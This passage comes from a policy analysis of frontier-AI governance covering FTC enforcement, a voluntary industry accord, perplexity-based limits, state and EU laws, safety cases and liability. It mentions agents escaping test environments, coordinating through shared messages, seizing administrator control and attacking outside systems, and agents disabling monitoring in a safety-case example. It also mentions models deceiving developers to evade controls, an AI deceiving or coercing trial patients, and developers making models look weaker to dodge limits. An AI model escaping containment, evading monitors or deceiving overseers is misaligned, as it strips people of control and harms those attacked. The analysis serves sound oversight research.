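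Whether a safety promise is material could also be disputed. A hospital that buys an AI model cares how well the developer protects its data, but it is less clear that the hospital would choose a different supplier because nobody had audited an unreleased model. Most people hurt by a catastrophe wouldn't be customers and may never have heard the promise.

Because the misleading claim is itself the violation, the FTC could in principle act against a false announcement of an audit before any model caused harm. But it would have to discover that the announcement was false, and under the accord the evidence stays inside the company. The FTC's other power, over unfair practices, generally requires actual or likely substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5, so it obtains an order and seeks fines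 if the company breaks it.

### What the FTC has been willing to pursue

The FTC's treatment of a small company called Rytr shows how much depends on who leads the agency. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could generate consumer reviews, and in 2024 the FTC voted three to two to impose an order on it. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented. He objected to punishing the developer of a general tool for how other people might misuse it. Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* reports that the complaint hadn't alleged that any user had posted one of the draft reviews. In December 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC cancelled the order without a request from the company.

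Like Rytr, a model capable of catastrophe would have caused no demonstrated harm until somebody used it. If the FTC acts only on demonstrated harm, it can punish the developer afterwards but can't prevent the first disaster. However, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. A lie about an audit is a false claim of this kind.

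The summer's break-ins made the FTC more active, and by the end of September it had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the nonprofit that studied the Hugging Face attack. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation reportedly covers controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents left their test environments. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). That would go considerably further than METR's own investigation, whose scope OpenAI set.

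The investigation is still a response to harm that had already occurred. The White House also may not have designed the accord with the FTC in mind. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misused AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. Five days later, however, he gave Ferguson a leading role in the Super Intelligence Force.

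### Evaluators inside a developer, or a body for the industry

Before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a closer form of checking. His September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported.

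Embedded evaluators could see events that an occasional auditor would have to reconstruct, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator working at OpenAI on 27 June could have asked why the test was continuing after the alarm. Inspectors can still miss serious problems, though. INPO's inspectors visited Peach Bottom and apparently did not notice that operators were sleeping on duty. An evaluator who is there every day is more likely to notice such things, but may also come to depend on the goodwill of the people nearby.

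This commitment binds only the company that makes it, and the company can withdraw the invitation. Its value depends on whether the evaluator can talk to any employee, whether it can warn outsiders without permission, and what happens if the company dismisses it. These details matter less for an ordinary audit. A guaranteed right to announce its own dismissal would make the evaluator harder to remove quietly.

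Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, favoured an industry standards body. Such a body could apply one set of rules to many developers, so a company couldn't choose the most lenient auditor. It could also employ permanent inspectors instead of relying on visits from rivals' engineers. But, like Responsible Care, it would have little power over a company willing to leave.

The accord takes a small step in this direction, since the signatories will meet to set standards. But Crowell & Moring warn that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating to "pace" AI. Antitrust law could weaken enforcement here, as it did in the chemical industry.

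The Paris call of November and the Dumfries House Principles of December added to the season's declarations. Such declarations can influence opinion, and legislators may later borrow from them. But they restrain a developer only if it has accepted a specific duty and outsiders can check whether it has complied.

### A common limit based on perplexity

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on AI development, measured by perplexity. A common limit addresses the main weakness of one developer pausing alone. In the two-developer game, both developers would gain from a limit that made them careful, but either would gain even more by secretly breaking it. The limit therefore has to be defined by something others can measure.

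Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which may be words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives the whole sequence a probability of *P*, its perplexity on that text is (1/*P*)^(1/*N*). For example, if a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

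There are good reasons to base a limit on perplexity. Developers can measure it while a model is still training, before there is a product. It usually falls smoothly as a model gets larger and learns from more text, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable in general. A limit on computing power, the obvious alternative, doesn't account for better training methods. A developer that finds a way to train twice as efficiently can build a stronger model under the same limit, but the improvement would show up in the model's perplexity.

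### Why scores per token can't be compared

Developers split text into tokens differently, and this can change a model's perplexity without changing how well it predicts. Take the word "unbelievable" and two models that each give the whole word a probability of 1/64:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | unbeliev + able | un + believ + able |
| Probability of each token | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Probability of the whole word | 1/64 | 1/64 |
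| Perplexity per token | 8 | 4 |
| Bits per character | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The models predict the word equally well, but a rule that banned perplexity below 5 would stop Model B and allow Model A. A developer close to the limit could make its model appear weaker by switching to longer tokens.

Dividing the bits of information by the length of the text corrects for this, because the length doesn't depend on the tokens. A probability of 1/64 corresponds to 6 bits, because 2⁶ is 64. The word has 12 characters, so both models score 6/12, or 0.5 bits per character. Researchers often use bits per byte (a byte is a small, fixed unit of computer storage) because this also works for alphabets in which a character takes up several bytes. For the comparison to be fair, all developers would have to use the same test text. The objection about tokens is therefore correct but doesn't rule out the proposal.

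### Ways around the limit

A harder problem to fix is that, although a developer wants its model to look good on an ordinary benchmark, a limit gives it a reason to make the model look bad. It could do this by flattening the model's probabilities. If the model lowers its probability for the correct token from 90% to 60%, its perplexity on that token rises from about 1.1 to about 1.7. But the correct token is still its first choice, so its answers may be just as good. An inspector with access to the model can undo this by adjusting the probabilities and recording the best score the model achieves, but an inspector who has only the published score can't.

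The developer could also submit a weaker model and hide the stronger one. Inspectors would need to know about every large training run, perhaps from records of the computers used. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that such secrecy undermines an understanding between rivals to slow down.

A more basic difficulty is that a model can become more dangerous without getting better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused in August, can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and may even make them worse. A model could therefore stay within the limit while becoming far better at breaking into computer systems. Choosing the test text carefully would only partly help. A limit on perplexity could slow the first stage of training for everybody, but it would have to be combined with tests of what the finished system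 can do.

Even a well-measured limit needs legal permission, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products looks much like the conduct antitrust law exists to prevent. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on such limits. His suspicion is reasonable, since established companies could use a common limit to hold back newcomers. But without an exemption or a government rule, a developer that wants to stop only if its rivals do has no lawful way to be sure that they will.

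### The case for moving quickly

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. The companies signed it eleven weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, while bills in Congress were still waiting for a vote. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it was a start and not the only thing the industry would ever do. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves questions unanswered.

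The accord's other attraction is flexibility. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in AI had made an earlier congressional report's ideas for legislation obsolete. If a law had fixed its tests in 2024, they might well not have covered swarms of agents that leave each other messages. Under the accord, companies can revise their controls as soon as a new danger appears, but they can also relax them just as quickly without any outsider's agreement. The safety frameworks were flexible in the same way, and the developers used that flexibility both to tighten and to relax them.

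Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, dismissed the accord and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). That description is too broad to apply to every industry programme, since there is evidence that Responsible Care prevented some accidents. It is more persuasive about this accord, which lacks both a regulator like the one behind INPO and public data like the emissions reports King and Lenox used to check on the chemical companies.

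The accord also has only six signatories, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Palantir's chief executive Alex Karp attended the White House event but didn't sign, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Microsoft, which joined the commitments of 2023, isn't a signatory, and neither are Mistral AI and Zhipu, which signed the international commitments in Seoul. Any developer outside the group can train a frontier model without an auditor and without breaking a promise, so the FTC would have no false claim to pursue.

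The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", but it sets no date and names no event that would trigger this. After signing, Amodei told reporters at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

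## Legal duties on frontier developers, and approval before training or release

The White House accord sets no date for turning its commitments into law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have already made similar steps mandatory, but none requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

A developer that has to publish its safety policy and report incidents can't keep them to itself. If it must also be audited, outsiders get access to its records. An approval requirement would prevent the developer from deciding alone when to train or release a model.

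| Law | Main duty | Applies from | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with faster incident reports | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general |
| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 | The same, with a yearly audit | January 2028, some other duties from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general |
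| European Union, AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks and give officials access | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

### What California requires developers to disclose

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ basic calculations. The full duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

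These large developers must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for catastrophic capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages the dangers of models it uses internally. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

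Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework now risks a fine as well as criticism. But the law sets no minimum for the safeguards in a framework, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. It published and explained the change, and the law did not require it to keep the original promise.

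SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban goes further than the FTC's power over deceptive claims, because it applies even if a statement wouldn't affect consumers' choices, and the attorney general can seek a fine for the first violation.

### Which incidents a developer must report

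Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of event:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
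- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so only the last item on the list might cover it. Lawyers could argue over whether agents that left each other messages and took control of an internal service had deceived OpenAI. The Medicare breach fits the list even less well. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report either incident. The law also doesn't require a developer whose model has attacked an organisation to warn that organisation.

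Legislators chose this narrow definition. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. That excluded many near misses, the kind of event nuclear operators are supposed to learn from before somebody gets hurt.

The public will learn little from the reports developers do file. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders therefore can't use the published totals to compare developers the way King and Lenox compared chemical companies.

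### New York's version, and what legislators removed

New York began with a stricter bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with wording taken almost entirely from California's law, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported. Legislators negotiated a few stronger terms back in, but not the ban on release.

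The amended text from the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. This period starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until its investigation is complete. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with this office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies only the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the act doesn't let the office reject a filing because a model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

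Other provisions were also weakened or dropped before the bills became law. California cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on independent audits in an August 2025 version of SB 53, but the enacted law has no such section. Route Fifty attributes California's changes to pressure from wealthy developers. Companies can therefore influence the laws that regulate them, but they still have to obey the final law even if they dislike it.

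### An audit that a developer can't decline

Illinois made outside audits compulsory in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

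The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the act doesn't mention an investor that owns stakes in both. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

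These rules go well beyond the White House accord, under which an auditor's findings can stay with the board. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, and examines internal controls, such as whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. But the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer with weak rules could get a good report. And no provision stops a developer from releasing a model after a bad report.

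Developers choose and pay their auditors but can't make the fee depend on the result, which prevents an obvious form of bribery. However, a careful auditor may then earn no more than a careless one, and in Bova and colleagues' model, poor auditors did best under that arrangement. The lead auditor must sign the published report, so a careless one at least risks their professional reputation. Illinois could go further by penalising auditors who miss violations that later come to light.

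A yearly audit is also slow compared with the technology. The agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face two months after their first shared note, so a yearly audit might have come long after the attack.

### California's optional auditors

California took a different approach in September 2026 with Senate Bill 813. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by 1 January 2028, a way to designate "independent verification organizations". These are AI auditors that have shown the state they can assess risks competently and independently. The law specifies that designating an auditor doesn't amount to endorsing any AI system.

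The law expressly doesn't require anyone to engage a designated auditor or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI in California, so its audit scheme is a voluntary incentive.

An audit carried out to a standard identified under the law gives a developer a small legal benefit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could present the audit as evidence that it took care, but the court could still hold the developer responsible. A developer that ignores the standards isn't liable for that reason alone.

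SB 813 could still help by creating a supply of qualified auditors, whom Illinois will need in the same month. CIO Dive reports that California's governor signed it together with a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors. An earlier, more ambitious version from January 2026 would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

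### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

A developer that opposes these duties can ask the federal government to override them. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, according to the National Law Review. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge or discourage state laws, but it can't repeal them. Congress can override them, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

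The effect of overriding the state laws would depend on what Congress replaced them with. One national regulator with the power to inspect developers could do more than three state attorneys general, and companies would have a single set of rules. A federal law that replaced the state duties with voluntary standards would let developers again make the choices these laws have just taken away. Illinois has anticipated part of this problem by letting a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules require audits at least as strict.

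Governor JB Pritzker said at the Illinois signing that the states were acting because Congress and the president had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal. State laws that closely resemble each other may make a national law easier to write.

### Europe's power to examine and restrict a model

The EU AI Act gives officials more control. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

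The European Commission can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists failure to comply with such a request as a ground for a fine, along with refusing access to the model and supplying misleading information.

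This comes closer to approval than anything in the American laws, but a developer may release its model first, and the Commission then has to find a reason to act. A few weeks' delay may be tolerable for a biased chatbot, but if a developer has released model weights that anyone can download, a later order to withdraw them can't retrieve the copies.

### When a fine costs less than a delay

A developer with $50 billion in annual turnover could face a European fine of up to 3% of that, or $1.5 billion. Whether the fine would persuade it to delay a dangerous release depends on what the delay would cost. If the new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, half of it profit, and the developer would lose only the profit from the months it waits, each month of delay would cost about $417 million.

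| Length of delay | Profit lost | Chance of the maximum fine needed to make waiting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $0.42 billion | More than 28% |
| Three months | $1.25 billion | More than 83% |
| Six months | $2.5 billion | No chance is high enough |

A fine alone could therefore justify a short delay but not a long one. Even a month's delay might cost a developer more than the fine if customers moved permanently to a rival, though waiting would cost less than the table suggests if they only bought later. The Commission's power to restrict a model may matter more than the fine, because it can take away the profit from an early release.

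On the same assumptions, the developer would earn back California's maximum fine of $1 million in less than two hours, and the $3 million maximum in New York or Illinois in just over five hours. Fines of this size are unlikely to change a decision about a major release, although an attorney general can pursue several violations at once and a public lawsuit may frighten customers and investors. The American laws can force developers to produce information, but someone else has to use it to restrain them.

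### What a developer would have to show before acting

Under an approval requirement, a developer could not train or release a system until a regulator had accepted its safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. That extension would cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

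A safety case for training a group of agents might have these parts:

1. The claim is that no agent will cause serious harm outside the developer's own systems during the training run.
2. The argument is that agents can't reach the internet and that, if one does, monitoring will alert staff in time to stop it.
3. The evidence includes attempts to make agents escape, records of earlier alarms, and drills in which staff shut down a run.
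4. The challenge comes from reviewers who didn't write the case and who look for reasons it could be wrong.

Suppose the evidence shows that isolation fails in one run out of 100 and that monitoring misses one escape in ten. The developer can conclude that an unnoticed escape will happen in one run out of 1,000 only if the two protections fail independently. If an agent that escapes can also switch off the monitoring, the figure is one in 100. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had administrator-level control of an internal service, so a good reviewer would ask about this possibility.

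Britain has used safety cases in this way for offshore oil and gas since the early 1990s. After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required operators to submit a safety case for each installation. An operator can't start production until the regulator accepts the case. The operator has to identify what could cause a major accident and show how it controls those dangers. The regulator's specialists question the case, and inspectors visit to check that the installation matches it. The operator must submit a revised case before making a major change.

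A safety case can fail when nobody seriously challenges its argument. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although its contractor had prepared a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case was full of errors and that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI developer in a hurry could easily make the same assumption about a model that resembles its previous one.

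### Measurements that approval would need

Nobody can reliably predict, before training, which dangerous skills a new model will have. Even if developers correctly predict how far its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) will fall, they can't tell from that whether it will be able to break into a hospital's computers.

Testing a finished model helps, but it shows only what testers managed to get the model to do. Anthropic's biology tests had become inconclusive by early 2026, so a regulator that demanded conclusive evidence might have had to refuse every application.

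Some useful quantities, such as how often agents escape, are easier to measure. To show with 95% confidence that agents escape in fewer than one task in a million, a developer needs about three million independent tasks without an escape. That is feasible for a company with billions of test and training runs. However, the tasks have to resemble those the agents will face later, and the monitoring has to detect every escape. The agents also must not influence each other, so the 1,200 agents that shared a message board in July don't count as 1,200 independent trials.

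A regulator could rely less on uncertain predictions by approving training in stages. The developer would get permission to use a set amount of computing power, stop to test the model, and then apply to continue. Each stage would limit how far the model could advance beyond the last tested version. The regulator could also require the developer to assume that the model is dangerous and prove that its containment would hold. Both methods would slow training and still require judgement, but they would let a regulator approve training without first knowing everything the model could do.

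### Whether regulators know enough

A common objection is that regulators understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, and the lack of measurements strengthens it. A safety case partly answers this objection by making the developer explain its reasoning. Finding a gap in an argument about monitoring takes less knowledge than building the model. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes, which can help pay for the necessary experts.

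Expertise doesn't guarantee a good decision, though. Before the damage at Davis-Besse, the NRC's nuclear specialists shared the industry's mistaken confidence in routine inspections. An AI regulator would need reviewers who don't share the developer's assumptions, and the authority to keep a model on hold while they disagree with the developer.

Fixed rules also become outdated quickly. A developer with better training methods might build a dangerous model using fewer than 10²⁶ calculations and fall outside the American laws. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's office can add some reporting requirements itself. Safety cases adapt more easily because the developer has to address whatever dangers its current model presents, including any that legislators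 don't know about.

### Whether large companies would benefit

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, according to the Daily Herald. Critics of licensing see such support as a sign that established companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. If a safety case cost $20 million to prepare, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion but 4% for one that brings in $500 million.

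Another, more innocent explanation is that a company that already pays for safety tests has good reason to want its rivals to pay for them too. In the two-developer game, both companies gain from a rule that makes them both careful. Companies' support for a rule is therefore weak evidence about whether it is good for everyone else.

To protect small companies, the state laws apply the heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic information and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a framework or an audit. The threshold is a sensible way to limit costs, but it is poorly suited to preventing catastrophes because a model's ability to help with a weapon doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies' models might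 require further legislation. Under an approval system, it would make more sense to subsidise the review of a small company's dangerous model than to exempt it.

### Developers that move abroad

Moving its head office wouldn't by itself free a developer from the existing laws. The RAISE Act covers models that operate even partly in New York, and the EU's rules apply to companies based elsewhere that offer models in Europe. To avoid these rules, a developer would have to give up sales in rich markets.

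Approval before training is harder to enforce this way. A company could train a model in a country without such a rule and use it internally for months before offering it to anyone. If the company lost control of the model, the harm could cross borders, as the attack on Australia's Medicare portal did. A national approval system would reduce the danger from domestic training but would give foreign rivals a chance to catch up.

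An international agreement could close this gap if each government could check that the others were complying. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so it is easier to detect than ordinary software development. Countries could declare their large data centres and let inspectors count the chips. The data centres would keep records of the computations they run, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen segments to check that the records were accurate.

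Inspectors would need to repeat only a small share of the segments. If they checked 1% of all segments, and a forbidden training run took up 300 of them, they would have about a 95% chance of checking at least one of those 300. This works only if a check reliably exposes a false record and the developer can't predict which segments the inspectors will choose. It also doesn't work for undeclared data centres, which governments would have to look for through chip sales, electricity use and satellite images. A country might also object that inspectors could steal its companies' secrets.

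Such checks could show how much computing power a developer had used and whether it had permission, but not that the resulting model was safe, so countries would still have to agree on what a good safety case contains. The checks could also give a developer some assurance that its rivals were waiting too. Lacking that assurance, Anthropic and OpenAI each made exceptions to their promises for when a rival doesn't take the same care.

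## Liability, insurance and the cost of a catastrophe

A regulator that approves training has to decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough. Liability law leaves that decision to the developer and makes it pay if the decision turns out badly. A court can enforce that payment, but the threat of it restrains a company only as far as the company has something to lose.

### When a precaution pays for itself

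A company that looks only at its own finances will take a precaution if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of an accident × loss the company would itself bear

For society the condition is the same, except that the last term is the whole loss, whoever bears it.

Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. It prevents $8 billion a year in expected losses to society, eight times its cost. But a company that can lose at most $100 billion saves only $0.8 billion a year in expected losses, so it declines. The measure would pay for itself only if the company had more than $125 billion to lose.

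The company in this example accepts the same probabilities as everybody else, so it isn't ignorant or overconfident. An ethics-based incentive would have to cover the difference between the cost and the company's own gain. That difference is $0.2 billion a year here, but $0.92 billion a year for a company with only $10 billion to lose.

### Companies that can't pay for the harm they cause

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court might award against it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens liability. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because either takes everything they have. Such a person may be too careless, and may also take up activities too dangerous to be worthwhile. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100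 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

A company's incentive to take care depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that negligence gives a judgment-proof company a stronger reason to be careful, because adequate care frees it from liability. If courts treated the $1 billion measure as the required standard, any company with more than $100 billion to lose would adopt it, whereas under strict liability the threshold is $125 billion. However, courts would have to know which precaution the developer should have taken.

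Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. A company may be able to pay every copyright claim against it but not the damages from a pandemic. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, finds little sign of the traditional judgment-proof problem among the major developers. He thinks the race for market share and founders' optimism distort their decisions more. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story from autumn 2026 carried by Hindustan Times, also says the biggest developers could cover many liabilities, but adds that a major incident could exceed their financial reserves.

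Governments could keep out companies with too few assets. But *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) points out that this may exclude some companies that ought to be allowed to operate. A chemical plant might impose expected losses of $100,000, which its owner could easily pay, and yet have a small chance of an accident that costs millions. Other remedies include making parent companies liable, prosecuting individuals, and regulating safety directly.

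### Charging for the disaster before it happens

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that developers pay for the worst disasters in advance. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the plan, describes two obstacles in US law. The first is that victims generally have to prove negligence by naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and courts don't accept "not building the system" as one. The second is that most of the expected harm comes from disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

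Weil proposes strict liability to address the first obstacle and punitive damages to address the second. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Courts add punitive damages to the victim's compensation, so under his proposal a developer whose system caused a small harm would also pay for the risk of a larger disaster that the same conduct had created.

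His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them. Several become ill and can sue. The developer was lucky that the flaw appeared in a drug trial and not somewhere it could do more harm, and punitive damages would make the developer pay for having taken that risk.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for the punitive award to one victim:

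*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

- *N* is the expected harm, as it stood when the developer acted, that no victim could ever collect.
- *C*ₚ is this victim's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is all the collectable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause.
- *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this kind of injury also reduce the uncollectable risk, and *E*ₐ is the average for all the collectable injuries. If halving the risk of the injury also halves the larger risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If it cuts the larger risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2.

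A $1 trillion disaster would leave $900 billion uncollectable from the developer with $100 billion. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected uncollectable harm, *N*, is $9 billion a year. If the same flaw also has a 20% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, and there is no other collectable harm, the expected collectable harm is $20 million a year. The punitive award after such an accident is then $9 billion × 100/20, or $45 billion, which the company can pay.

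If the company adopts the safety measure, *N* falls to $1.8 billion and the award falls to $9 billion. The table shows what the company expects to pay each year, assuming the smaller accident remains as likely as before.

| Expected yearly payment | Without the measure | With the measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages after the small accident | $9 billion | $1.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
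| The company's own loss in the disaster | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |

The company now saves $8 billion by spending $1 billion, and that saving equals society's gain. The result depends on the jury dividing by the harm expected beforehand. Weil suggests estimating this figure from the harm the system has actually done, but here the jury would then divide by $100 million instead of $20 million. The punitive award would shrink to $9 billion, and the company would expect to pay for only a fifth of the uncollectable risk.

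### Whom to sue, and for how much

One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil says a victim could potentially sue all three, and any whose part was abnormally dangerous would be strictly liable. In most states, the victim could collect the full amount from one company, which would then have to recover the others' shares from them. That works if the victim can identify the system responsible. When harm comes from interactions between many developers' AI agents, Trout doubts that a court could trace it to any one developer without changes to the law.

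The Hugging Face intrusion was simpler, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI and the harm was small enough to pay for. But a jury applying Weil's formula would still have had to decide how much catastrophic risk OpenAI created by running those tests. Weil suggests testing whether a system could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. Adding the results gives only a minimum for the total risk, because nobody can list every way a catastrophe could happen.

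Small differences in the estimated probability of extinction change the award enormously. At $10 million a life, a common official value in the United States, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then has an expected cost of $80 billion, and a one-in-10,000 chance $8 trillion. Expert witnesses for the two sides could easily give estimates that far apart.

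Weil replies that juries needn't be accurate in each case, because a developer still expects to pay roughly the right amount if their errors aren't biased in one direction. He adds that a regulator who writes detailed safety rules needs to know both how large the risk is and what to do about it, whereas liability leaves the second question to the developer. His reply is stronger for harms that lead to many lawsuits than for harms that might lead to a single award large enough to ruin the developer. Trout (2024) also predicts in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that developers may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research, because the awards would give such a vague signal about what to fix.

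Bankruptcy also limits Weil's plan. If the small accident had a 1% chance instead of 20%, the punitive award would be $900 billion without the safety measure and $180 billion with it. Either sum would bankrupt the company, so the measure would no longer save it anything in punitive damages. Weil concedes that his plan works poorly if developers expect such small accidents to be rare. Worse, a developer that prevented the small accident altogether would never face the award, even if the disaster remained just as likely.

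US law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits how far these damages can exceed ordinary compensation. Weil therefore expects that legislators, not judges, would have to adopt this part of the plan. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability could make insurance much more expensive and so harm the people it is meant to protect.

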